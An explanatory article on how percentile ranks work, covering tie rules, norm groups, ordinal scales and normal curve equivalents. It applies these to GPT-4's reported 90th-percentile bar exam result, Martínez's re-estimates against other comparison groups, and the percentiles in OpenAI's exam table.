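# AI exam scores reported as percentiles of human test-takers: who is in the comparison group, and why percentiles are not equal steps

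## What a percentile rank says and what it leaves out

A percentile rank is the percentage of people in a stated group whose scores are below a given score. Schools, universities and licensing bodies use percentile ranks to show examinees where they stand among others who took the same exam. AI developers have adopted the practice and often report a model's result on an exam written for people as a percentile of human test-takers. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers.

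A percentile rank is easy to understand, which is most of its appeal, but it is also easy to misread. It depends on who is in the comparison group, and the difference between two percentile ranks is a share of those people, not an amount of skill. Specialists in psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, addressed both issues long before language models existed, though they still disagree about how much arithmetic is valid with test scores.

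### Counting the people below

Suppose ten people take a short quiz and score 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7. Five of them scored below 4 and two scored exactly 4. The usual textbook formula counts everyone below a score and half of those who tie with it:

percentile rank = 100 × (number below + half the number tied) / N

where N is the size of the group. A score of 4 therefore has a percentile rank of 100 × (5 + 1) / 10 = 60. Two other rules are in common use. Leave the ties out and the same score ranks 50th; count them in full and it ranks 70th.

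Guides to testing give different rules for calculating a percentile rank. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of slides for a university psychology course, uses the formula above. The Michigan Assessment Consortium counts everyone whose score was "the same as or lower". The University of Minnesota's *Glossary* of testing terms counts scores "at or below" the given one but then explains a rank of 72 as doing better than 72 percent of the group, which follows only when nobody else has the same score.

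How much the rule for counting ties matters depends on the exam. The gap between the strictest and the most generous rule equals the share of the group with the same score. That share may be less than one percentile point (a difference of one between two percentile ranks) on an exam with hundreds of possible scores, but it can be large on an exam with few. In the psychology slides' example, 52 people take a test and seven of them score 27, which puts a score of 27 at the 21st, 28th or 35th percentile, depending on the rule.

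The best scorer in the quiz, with 7, ranks 90th, 95th or 100th, depending on the rule. Someone outside the group who took the quiz later and scored 8 would rank 100th under every rule, because no one in the group ties with an 8. A language model is normally outside the group too, since it did not take the exam with the people in the comparison, and it can get a score that none of them got.

A percentile rank is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a hard exam, someone may get 40 percent of the questions right and still outscore 90 percent of test-takers.

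### Who is in the group

A percentile rank depends on what psychometricians call the norm group, the people whose scores supply the comparison, so the same answers can get a different rank when the group changes. In an invented example, all school-leavers average 500 points on an exam, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 100, while applicants to one selective university average 600, with a standard deviation of 80. If both groups' scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a score of 650 is at the 93rd percentile among school-leavers and the 73rd among applicants. Going from 600 to 650 also adds a different number of percentile points in each group, 9 among school-leavers and 23 among applicants.

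Neither group is the correct one. According to the University of Minnesota glossary, a student belongs at once to a classroom, a school, a district, a state and a nation, and can have a different rank in each. Test publishers therefore offer several sets of norms. *Local and national norms*, from the publisher MHS, quotes professional guidance that local norms are often useful alongside published ones, especially where the local population "differs markedly" from the national one. The groups a person belongs to narrow the choice, so a publisher compares a ten-year-old with other ten-year-olds. A model has no age, school year or district, so whoever reports its rank has more freedom to choose the comparison group.

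The professional rules on norm groups come from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of the National Council on Measurement in Education, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association. The three American bodies' *History of the Standards* traces the series back to recommendations the APA published in 1954. Standard 5.8 of the 2014 edition states, "Norms, if used, should refer to clearly described populations." These populations should include the people with whom test users would ordinarily want to compare their own examinees. The 1999 edition had the same wording. Under Standard 5.9, a report on norms should give the exact population, the sampling procedure and participation rate, any weighting, the dates of testing, descriptive statistics, and some indication of how precise the norms are.

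A bare "90th percentile of test-takers" doesn't specify which sitting of the exam the scores came from, how many people took it, or whether the percentile is based on all of them or only a sample.

Many norm groups are samples, so the percentile ranks calculated from them have sampling error. If the true rank of a score is 90 and the publisher tested 100 people drawn at random, the standard error of the estimated rank is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentile points. With 1,000 people it is just under 1. Oosterhuis, van der Ark and Sijtsma, in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals of Norm Statistics*, observe that researchers seldom report such errors, and derive formulas for them that cover percentile ranks among other statistics. An exam body that counts every candidate avoids this kind of error, but its candidates may still not be the people a reader has in mind.

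A percentile rank is a norm-referenced score, which compares a result with other people's results, whereas a criterion-referenced score compares it with a fixed standard. According to the National Academies' glossary, a criterion-referenced test lets users estimate how much of a specified body of content someone has learned, and a cut score is the point at which the interpretation changes, for instance from fail to pass. The psychology slides classify the Graduate Record Examination, used for admission to American graduate schools, as norm-referenced, and qualifying exams for doctors and airline pilots as criterion-referenced. Every candidate can pass a pilot's exam, but they cannot all rank above the 90th percentile of their own group. The same answers can be scored both ways with different outcomes, since someone near the top of a weak group may fail and someone near the bottom of a strong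 group may pass.

### Order without distance

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they disagreed about what measurement was. To resolve this, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that measurement in the broadest sense is assigning numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different types of scale. The types differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information.

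On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any substitution is harmless as long as different labels stay different. An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where squaring the numbers or stretching the top of the scale loses nothing as long as the order stays the same. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so the only harmless changes are multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding a constant. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so the only harmless change is multiplying every value by a positive constant.

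For Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if comparisons based on it still hold after any change to the numbers that preserves what the scale records. The median (the middle score) and percentiles suit an ordinal scale, which records only order. The mean and the standard deviation need an interval scale, which has equal steps. Suppose three pupils in class A score 4, 5 and 6, and three in class B score 1, 4 and 9. Class A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.7. Squaring every score leaves the pupils in the same order but gives class B the higher mean, 32.7 against 25.7, while class A still has the higher median. If the original scores recorded only order, there is no fact about which class did better on average, as measured by the mean.

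Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. He did not want to outlaw taking means on them, because "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results", but he warned that these means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. He was stricter about a common way of estimating percentiles when a table gives scores only in bands, which is to draw a straight line across the band. Stevens wrote that this is, strictly, "wholly out of bounds", because it assumes even spacing, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

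Percentile ranks pass his test well, since squaring every score on an exam leaves everyone's rank the same. But because ranks stay the same however one stretches the scores, they cannot show how far apart the scores were.

Ties aside, a percentile rank is the percentage of the norm group scoring at or below the examinee's score. Statisticians call the function that gives this share for every score the cumulative distribution. Its slope at any score is the density of people there, so an extra mark raises the rank most where people are crowded and least where they are sparse. In the slides' group of 52, going from a score of 26 to 27 raises the rank from 13 to 28, while going from 32 to 33 raises it only from 75 to 79. On a normal curve, moving up a tenth of a standard deviation passes 4 percent of the group when starting at the mean, but half a percent when starting two standard deviations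 above it.

Equal percentile gaps can correspond to very different gaps in score. In a normally distributed group, an examinee has to gain about 0.25 standard deviations to move from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 1.10 standard deviations, more than four times as much.

For the same reason, luck changes ranks more near the middle than near the top. A person's score can vary from one sitting to the next, so score reports sometimes print a percentile band, a range of ranks that allows for this error. If the error is 0.3 standard deviations either way and scores are normally distributed, someone at the middle of the group has a band from the 38th to the 62nd percentile, while someone two standard deviations above the middle has a band from about the 96th to the 99th. A rise of ten percentile points near the middle may therefore be mostly luck.

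### z-scores and normal curve equivalents

An obvious remedy is to report the distance itself. A z-score is an examinee's score minus the mean of the norm group, divided by the group's standard deviation. American school testing also uses the normal curve equivalent, or NCE, which RMC Research Corporation developed in 1976 to judge the effects of Title I, a federal programme of aid to schools. The formula is

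NCE = 50 + 21.06 × z

with z here taken from the normal curve at the examinee's percentile rank. The odd multiplier makes the new scale meet the old one at ranks 1, 50 and 99: the 99th percentile of a normal curve lies 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, and 49 / 2.326 is 21.06. Everywhere else they differ.

| Percentile rank | z-score on a normal curve | Normal curve equivalent |
|---|---|---|
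| 50 | 0.00 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 55.3 |
| 70 | 0.52 | 61.0 |
| 80 | 0.84 | 67.7 |
| 89 | 1.23 | 75.8 |
| 95 | 1.64 | 84.6 |
| 99 | 2.33 | 99.0 |

Percentile ranks and normal curve equivalents (NCEs) can give different results when averaged. A pupil who ranks 50th in reading and 99th in arithmetic has an average percentile rank of 74.5. The pupil's NCEs are also 50 and 99, with the same average, but an NCE of 74.5 corresponds to the 88th percentile. The University of Minnesota glossary recommends NCEs for averaging because they have "the properties of an equal interval score" and percentile ranks do not.

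There are two ways to calculate a z-score, and neither guarantees equal units of ability. One is to calculate it from the raw marks, which preserves their spacing. But the test publisher Pearson explains in its guidance on measuring growth that a given difference in raw points does not mean the same thing at different levels. Three more correct answers may be three more easy questions or the three hardest on the paper.

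The other way, called normalising, is to start from the percentile rank and look up the matching z-score on a normal curve. The NCE is calculated this way. But the percentile rank has already discarded the distances between scores, and a table of the normal curve cannot restore them. If every mark on an exam were squared, every NCE would stay the same. The even spacing of NCEs therefore comes entirely from the assumption that the ability being tested follows a normal curve in this norm group. The psychology slides give the better advice, which is to use normalised scores "very cautiously".

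The assumption that ability follows a normal curve cannot hold for every group at once. If ability in a subject is normally distributed in the whole population, it is not normally distributed among people admitted to a selective course, because selection has removed most of the lower part of the curve. Normalising scores within each group therefore produces two scales on which different differences count as equal, and at most one of them can be right.

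The figures of 0.25 and 1.10 standard deviations are therefore correct distances in ability only if ability itself, and not just the marks, follows a normal curve. Without that assumption, it is uncertain even that the step from the 89th to the 99th percentile is the larger one. Percentile points would be equal steps of ability only if the norm group had the same number of people at every level of ability. Few exam populations are spread that evenly, so there is reason to doubt that the steps are equal even without assuming a normal curve.

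### Lord's football numbers

The best-known attack on Stevens's rules is a two-page comic story by Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a professor teaches students that test scores must not be added because they are ordinal, but secretly computes the scores' means. The professor has a breakdown from guilt and, in retirement, sells shirt numbers to the university's football teams from a vending machine.

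The freshmen buy 1,600 numbers and complain that theirs are too low. Over the professor's protests, a statistician adds up all the numbers in the machine and finds a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The freshmen's numbers average 50.3. That shortfall of 4 is ten times the standard error for a sample of 1,600, and by a theorem that holds for any distribution, the chance of a deviation that large is below 1 in 100. The statistician concludes that somebody has tampered with the machine. When told that shirt numbers are only labels, the statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that." The professor then draws more than a billion samples, and only two have averages as far from the machine's mean as the freshmen's.

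The joke had a serious purpose. A year earlier, *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (Lord, 1952) had described the same case as an "earnest attempt" to dispel a "libel" on test scores and on the statistical work people do with them. The argument is that if means of shirt numbers can lead to a true and useful conclusion, the type of scale cannot settle which statistics are legitimate.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the numbers are only labels for the players, while the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. The story would be a counterexample to Stevens only if the conclusion concerned the same property that the numbers measure only as labels, and it does not. Zand Scholten and Borsboom also argue that the machine's bias, which the mean of its numbers indicates, lies on an interval scale,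 so the statistician followed Stevens's rules all along. One can doubt this second argument and still accept the first. Nothing in the story supports the claim that a player with number 60 has twice as much of anything as a player with number 30.

Some of the other objections are practical and have more force. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software were building Stevens's types into their programs as if the old criticisms had never appeared. They also argued that real data do not always fit one of the four types. Other critics, whom Zand Scholten and Borsboom also discuss, found that the statistics Stevens's rules forbid usually agree with the ones they permit. That is a fair reason not to worry too much about averaging exam marks. It is less reassuring for percentile ranks near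 the top of a group, where a modest departure from the assumed curve can greatly change the implied distance between ranks.

### What a difference between ranks does count

The exchange over Lord's story suggests that whether arithmetic on percentiles is sound depends on what the conclusion is about. If it is about people, the arithmetic is sound. When 40,000 candidates sit an exam, an examinee who moves from the 50th to the 60th percentile overtakes about 4,000 of them, and so does one who moves from the 89th to the 99th. These counts can be added, subtracted or expressed as a ratio. Stevens considered counting the foremost example of a ratio scale, so common that discussions of measurement usually leave it out.

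For many purposes, a headcount is the right thing to know. A university with places for a tenth of its applicants needs to know who is in the top tenth, not how far above the line they are. A percentile rank also gives an employer a count of how many of last year's candidates did better than a given applicant, and gives a reader the share of an exam's test-takers that a model outscored. When one percentile rank is subtracted from another, both must use the same norm group and the same rule for ties. The resulting count covers performance on that exam only.

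A percentile rank is misleading when read as an amount of ability. A developer might report that one model ranks at the 50th percentile on an exam and its successor at the 60th, and that on another exam the two rank at the 89th and 99th. On each exam, the successor overtook another 10% of the comparison group, but the ranks don't show how much better it became at either subject, so a reader can't conclude that it improved equally at both. Comparing the improvements requires the scores, how scores are distributed in each comparison group, and some reason to think that a point on one exam represents about as much ability as a point on the other.

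## GPT-4 and the bar exam: one score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it claimed that the model had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th. Eric Martínez, an MIT doctoral student with a Harvard law degree, later calculated that 298 would fall at the 68th, 62nd or 45th percentile, depending on which examinees are in the comparison group.

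### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the Uniform Bar Exam that GPT-4 took, publishes no percentiles. GPT-4's rank therefore can't be checked against the exam body's own figures, as it normally could be. State boards mostly release only pass rates, since a candidate for a licence just needs to pass.

OpenAI's methods appendix lists score distributions for several other exams, including the SAT, the Graduate Record Examination and a biology olympiad, but not for the bar exam. OpenAI credits "our collaborators at CaseText and Stanford CodeX" with running the bar exam. Casetext was a legal technology company, and CodeX is Stanford's centre for legal informatics.

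Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, therefore turned to the collaborators' own paper, which two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, had written with two Casetext employees. In their March 2023 draft, they explained in detail how they had arrived at the score, but compared it mainly with the average examinee's. They wrote in a footnote that, based on a chart from a recent sitting, GPT-4 would receive a combined score "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

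Other accounts soon left out the caution in that footnote. In the week of the launch, Karen Sloan of Reuters reported that the score put GPT-4 "in the 90th percentile of actual test takers". A month later, Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) described the model as "scoring in the 90th percentile". Neither phrase would prompt a reader to ask which state the test-takers came from or which month they sat the exam.

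### February and July

GPT-4's percentile depends heavily on which month's test-takers it is compared with. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the testers' paper, describes a three-part exam that takes 12 hours over two days.

| Part | Tasks | Time | Points available | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
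| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical tasks, such as drafting a memo | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |

These add up to 297. OpenAI reported 298, and Martínez also used 298, with 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for the two written parts combined. Examiners add the parts up, so a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. Each state sets its own pass mark. Most states that use the exam require between 260 and 270 points, most commonly 270.

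States hold the exam in July and February, and most people who take it in February have already failed in July. Martínez found that in Illinois in February 2021, 426 examinees were repeaters and 284 were taking the exam for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The overall pass rate was 43%, compared with 68% for the July exam.

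Until 2019, Illinois published charts that converted its bar exam scores into percentiles, which no other state did. Their median score is about 264 for February and 282 for July. A score of 270, which is a pass in most places, is at the 58th percentile in February but only the 37th in July. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile in February and the 70th in July. GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 89th percentile in February and the 68th in July, a drop of more than 20 percentile points for the same score in the same state.

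Another problem is that GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, while both charts describe Illinois candidates who took a similar exam. Illinois stopped publishing percentiles when it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. The charts are still the best-known public source, which may be why the testers used one, but that doesn't explain why they chose the February chart.

The gap between the two sittings also appears in recent national results. In March, NCBE (2026) reported an average of 131.2 on the multiple-choice part for the February 2026 sitting. In September, it reported an average of 140.7 for July. The July group was also much larger, with 44,472 examinees against 18,063 in February.

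### First-timers, and those who passed

Even the July group includes people who have failed before. They make up about 23% of it nationally and average 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice part. To avoid counting anyone twice, Martínez next estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers alone.

No one publishes the distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez assumed that it follows a normal curve, which can be drawn from its mean and standard deviation. The NCBE does publish first-timers' mean on the multiple-choice part, which is 143.8. Examiners scale the written marks to have about the same mean and spread as the multiple-choice scores, so Martínez used 143.8 as the written mean too, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

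The standard deviation had to come from a pass rate. If a pass mark is x, the mean is µ, and z is the point on the standard normal curve that has the failing share of candidates below it, then the standard deviation is

σ = (x − µ) / z

Martínez applied this to New York, which has more examinees than any other jurisdiction. The percentiles in the resulting tables fit a standard deviation of about 35 points. With a mean of 287.6 and New York's pass mark of 266, that corresponds to about 27% of first-timers failing there. About 27% of a normal curve lies below a z-score of −0.61, and (266 − 287.6) / −0.61 is about 35.

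GPT-4's score is then (298 − 287.6) / 35, or about 0.30, standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, 62% of people are below that point.

This estimate depends on some convenient assumptions, including an odd one that combines a national mean with the pass rate of a single state. An error in the standard deviation would hardly matter, because 298 is so close to the mean. With a standard deviation of 30 the rank would be 64th, and with 40 it would be 60th. An error in the mean would matter more. If first-timers averaged 5 points more, GPT-4 would drop to the 56th percentile. No plausible error would raise it to the 90th. With a standard deviation of 35, first-timers would have to average about 253 points, which is lower than the median of the February repeaters and first-timers together.

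For a comparison with lawyers, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the usual pass mark. One can do this by hand. On the estimated curve, a score of 270 ranks 31st, so of every 100 first-timers 31 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100. Those 62 include all 31 who failed, which leaves 31 who passed:

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.31 / 0.69 = 0.45

GPT-4 is at the 45th percentile of first-timers who passed. Martínez's abstract gives this figure as the 48th percentile, and journalists repeated it, but it appears to be a slip. In the paper's tables, a score of 300 ranks 48th among those who passed and a score of 290 ranks 31st, so GPT-4's 298 should be at about the 45th. The results section also gives the 45th. Other numbers changed slightly between versions. An earlier abstract of *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* puts GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-timers, not the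 62nd.

Martínez also ranked the two halves of the exam separately.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 scored well on the multiple-choice section, but its essay scores were average or worse relative to every comparison group except the February test-takers. Martínez emphasizes the essay result because writing is closer to lawyers' daily work.

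The 15th percentile in the bottom row is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half, as though all of them had failed the exam. Some of them passed because their multiple-choice scores made up for it, and GPT-4 outscored those people on the written half. Martínez concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to balance, though they may not. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, for instance, the same normal curves would put GPT-4's written score near the 20th percentile of those who passed, which is still low.

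In a talk to lawyers, covered in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that first-time test-takers seem the most accurate comparison group, or those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Martínez also said that people have little reason to prepare far beyond the pass mark and may sensibly spend the effort elsewhere. A percentile among those who passed therefore compares GPT-4 with people who were mostly not trying to get the highest score they could.

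Each of the four percentiles is correct, or nearly so, for some comparison group. But "the top 10% of test takers" is misleading because few readers would have its comparison group in mind. If no date is given, they will assume the comparison is with ordinary law graduates, who take the exam in July.

### How firm is the 298?

All of these percentiles depend on the score being correct. The multiple-choice half of it held up very well when Martínez repeated the test with official questions bought from a reseller. He tried ten combinations of prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), five times each. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly over these 50 runs, compared with 75.7% over the original 18. Neither changing the temperature nor asking the model to explain its answers made a detectable difference.

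Larger changes to the prompt did make a difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" before the question and its options. It got 79.5% right when it first received several sample questions with model answers and explanations. Those results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164 out of 200.

The difference is 17 questions on a 200-question test. It moves GPT-4 from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-timers on this part of the exam, and from the 48th to the 82nd among those who passed. A tester can choose which instructions to give a model, while a person sitting the exam gets one set. Here, that choice changes the percentile about as much as choosing between February and July test-takers for the comparison.

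The evidence for the written half is weaker. Katz and colleagues had no access to the official marking process, in which trained graders use a detailed guide for each question and first practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. Instead, two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, read GPT-4's answers and agreed on marks. For comparison they had "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes from real candidates. Maryland says these are not average passing answers and not necessarily perfect ones, and their marks are not public. The two graders knew they were marking a model, but they also showed selected answers to other lawyers, who gave equal or higher marks.

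GPT-4 also got the essay questions in an easier form than human test-takers do. The testers found that it wrote more detailed answers when given one subquestion at a time, so they split up the questions and lightly reworded the parts.

The conversion of marks into points is also weak. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts, which is 70%, and its 84 and 56 points are exactly 70% of the 120 and 80 available. On the real exam, states scale the written marks to the multiple-choice scores rather than converting them proportionally, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how well the other candidates wrote. A total of 140 is believable, since graders generally treat a 4 as a pass, but it could easily be off by several points in either direction.

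Martínez calculates that a written score just 9 points lower would drop GPT-4's rank on that half of the exam from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July examinees, and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers. Its total would then be 289, at about the 52nd percentile of first-timers on the same estimated curve.

The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer. It scored 28 points above a pass mark of 270, so the graders would have to have been extremely generous for it to have really failed. OpenAI found none of the questions in GPT-4's training data, although its check looked only for matching strings of 50 characters. Martínez objects more broadly that people sit this exam without books, while a model that has taken in an enormous amount of text is effectively sitting an open-book exam. This objection affects what any such score means, whichever comparison group is used.

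### The replies

Martínez's paper first circulated in May 2023. That month, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which anecdotal evidence suggested had harmed law students' learning.

Neither reason answers the objection. The first is about GPT-4's score, not the people it was compared with. The second applies equally to July, because Illinois published pre-pandemic charts for both months. Choosing February made the comparison much easier, although choosing pre-pandemic candidates may well have made it slightly harder.

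The two professors also promised that the final version would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding that have arisen in public discourse". It came out in April 2024 and cites Martínez's paper. Its main text gives no percentile for the whole exam. Katz and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored about 297 points, well above every state's pass mark, and that it beat the average human on multiple choice by 75.7% to 68.0%. They also write that they could not fully replicate the official grading, and they invite readers to judge the essays for themselves. These claims are more careful and easier to defend than the one that made the headlines.

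OpenAI has said very little about the percentile. It declined to comment for Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024). While Live Science was preparing *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson referred the journalist to the appendix of the technical report. The relevant line there credits the testers, Casetext and CodeX, who no longer give a percentile in their main text.

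Martínez was critical but still told Live Science that GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was "undoubtedly impressive." Martínez estimated that GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers and GPT-4 at the 62nd.

The press misreported the correction, as it had the original claim. Live Science reported that GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile of people "taking the test for the first time", but that figure was for people who had passed. It also reported that the model was in the top 10% only against repeat test-takers. The February group behind that figure is mostly repeaters, but in Illinois in 2021 two in five were first-timers.

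### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models answer more multistate bar questions correctly than GPT-4 did. In March 2026 the legal technology company Descrybe gave 200 of these questions to the general-purpose models ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026), each model missed between 13 and 23 questions, for scores of 88.5% to 93.5%. At its 2023 accuracy, GPT-4 would have missed about 49. Descrybe was advertising its own product, so it had no incentive to overstate its competitors' scores.

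Descrybe reported no percentiles, but Martínez's figures allow a rough guess. Between 70.9% and 79.5% correct, each extra percentage point added about 1.6 scaled points. If the same rate holds further up, and if Descrybe's questions were equally hard, the three models would score between about 179 and 187 out of 200, roughly the 98th to the 99th percentile among first-timers. This near the top, the ten-question gap between the best and worst models would change the percentile by only a point or two, whereas the 17-question gap between GPT-4's two prompts changed it by 23.

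Developers now also use bar questions as an ordinary benchmark, with no human comparison. One test in *Thomson* (2026) has 608 official multiple-choice questions, and the score is the share a model answers correctly.

Researchers working on the Japanese bar exam usually report points against the official pass mark, which needs no norm group either. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026), a model with specialised training scored 96 on the 2024 exam, where the pass mark was 93. By October, even small general models were passing the multiple-choice section, which is worth 175 points. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B passed the 2026 paper with a score of 101 when it could draw on retrieved legal texts. Two larger Japanese reasoning models with the same help failed, scoring 92 and 82.

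Results on written answers are worse, though they come mostly from older models. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts marked essays by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The average was 25.6 out of 100, and the experts rated none excellent. All three models were well behind the best available by the time the results appeared, so the marks are a poor guide to what current models can do.

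The same split appears in India. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average mark of past top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams tested, which select law students and judges. But on written papers from an exam for Supreme Court advocates, each of five graders gave the model a lower total than the human candidate. The smallest gap was 215.5 for the model against 224.5 for the candidate, and the largest was 194 against 244.

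Law professors at the University of Maryland have graded AI models on the same curve as their students. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that OpenAI's o3 received grades from A+ to B in 2025, and that GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better a year later. The grading scale may be part of the reason, because no grade is higher than an A+.

The newest models have been scored on other legal tests. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56%, and the next nine models were within 1.6 percentage points of it.

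Anyone who wants to rank a future model against bar candidates will need new data, because neither the Illinois charts nor Martínez's estimates will apply to scores on the redesigned exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination. Ten jurisdictions switched to it in July 2026, and the version GPT-4 took will end in February 2028, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*.

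## GPT-4's table of exams: percentiles that cannot be compared or subtracted

The bar exam is one of 34 exams and problem sets in a table that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. For 26 of them, the table gives the score as well as a percentile among human test-takers. OpenAI also plotted these percentiles on a chart, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 side by side for each exam. Even where the percentiles are accurate, they can't be used to compare one exam with another, and the gap between the two models doesn't measure how much progress was made.

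### From marks to percentiles

OpenAI used recent official past papers or practice papers from commercial study guides. Where GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in training, OpenAI also scored the exam without them and reported the lower result. It then had to turn the answers into the kind of score a person would receive, using "the best available approximations of the real methodologies". For the SAT, the best-known American university admission test, it took a conversion chart from an official sample paper, as republished on a test-preparation site. For the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), it used a formula:

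scaled score = 130 + 40 × share of questions correct

GPT-4's 163 on GRE Quantitative therefore means that it got about 82.5% of the questions right, and GPT-3.5's 147 means about 42.5%. OpenAI calls the formula official, but the real GRE gives stronger candidates a harder second section, so a linear formula can only approximate its scores.

Finally, OpenAI looked up each score in the most recent distribution of people's scores available for that exam. Its references include no such distribution for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, so GPT-4's 88th percentile on that test has no documented source. The same is true of its 90th percentile on the bar exam.

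Seven exams in the table have a single approximate percentile. Another 18 have a range, mostly because so many test-takers share each score that it covers more than one percentile.

### Exams with five possible results

Fifteen of those 18 are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take after university-level courses. Each student gets a whole-number grade from 1 to 5. College Board, which runs both the AP exams and the SAT, publishes the share of students who get each grade. The shares below come from its *2022 AP Score Distributions* (2022), and the last two columns are calculated by adding them up, starting from grade 1.

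| AP exam | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Percentiles of a 4 | Percentiles of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10.5% | 21.6% | 29.7% | 23.1% | 15.0% | 62nd–85th | 85th–100th |
| Calculus BC | 6.8% | 16.4% | 20.1% | 15.6% | 41.2% | 43rd–59th | 59th–100th |
| Chemistry | 22.5% | 23.6% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% | 71st–88th | 88th–100th |

The same addition reproduces every AP range that OpenAI printed, for both models.

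GPT-4 scored a 4 on both AP Calculus BC and AP Chemistry. OpenAI plotted the lower end of each score's percentile range "to be conservative", so the calculus result appears at the 43rd percentile and the chemistry result at the 71st. Even a 5, the top grade, in calculus would have appeared at the 59th percentile, below the 4 in chemistry.

OpenAI noted this problem under the chart, using AP Biology as its example. GPT-4 got a 5, the highest grade, but the chart puts it at the 85th percentile because 15% of students also got a 5. Plotting the lower end of the range counts only the students who scored below GPT-4. The usual textbook formula also counts half of those who tied with it, which would put GPT-4 at about the 92nd percentile in Biology and the 51st in Calculus BC. That change of rule alone would move its calculus result from below the middle of the group to above it.

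Using the lower end of each grade's percentile range avoids overstating a single result, but it can overstate or understate the difference between two models. In Biology, the chart puts GPT-3.5's 4 at the 62nd percentile and GPT-4's 5 at the 85th, an apparent gain of 23 percentile points. The real gain could be anywhere from almost zero, if GPT-3.5 just missed a 5 and GPT-4 just got one, to about 38 points, if GPT-3.5 barely got its 4 and GPT-4 answered everything correctly. In English Language, both models got a 2, which covers the 14th to the 44th percentile. The chart shows no gain there, though GPT-4 could have scored almost 30 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5.

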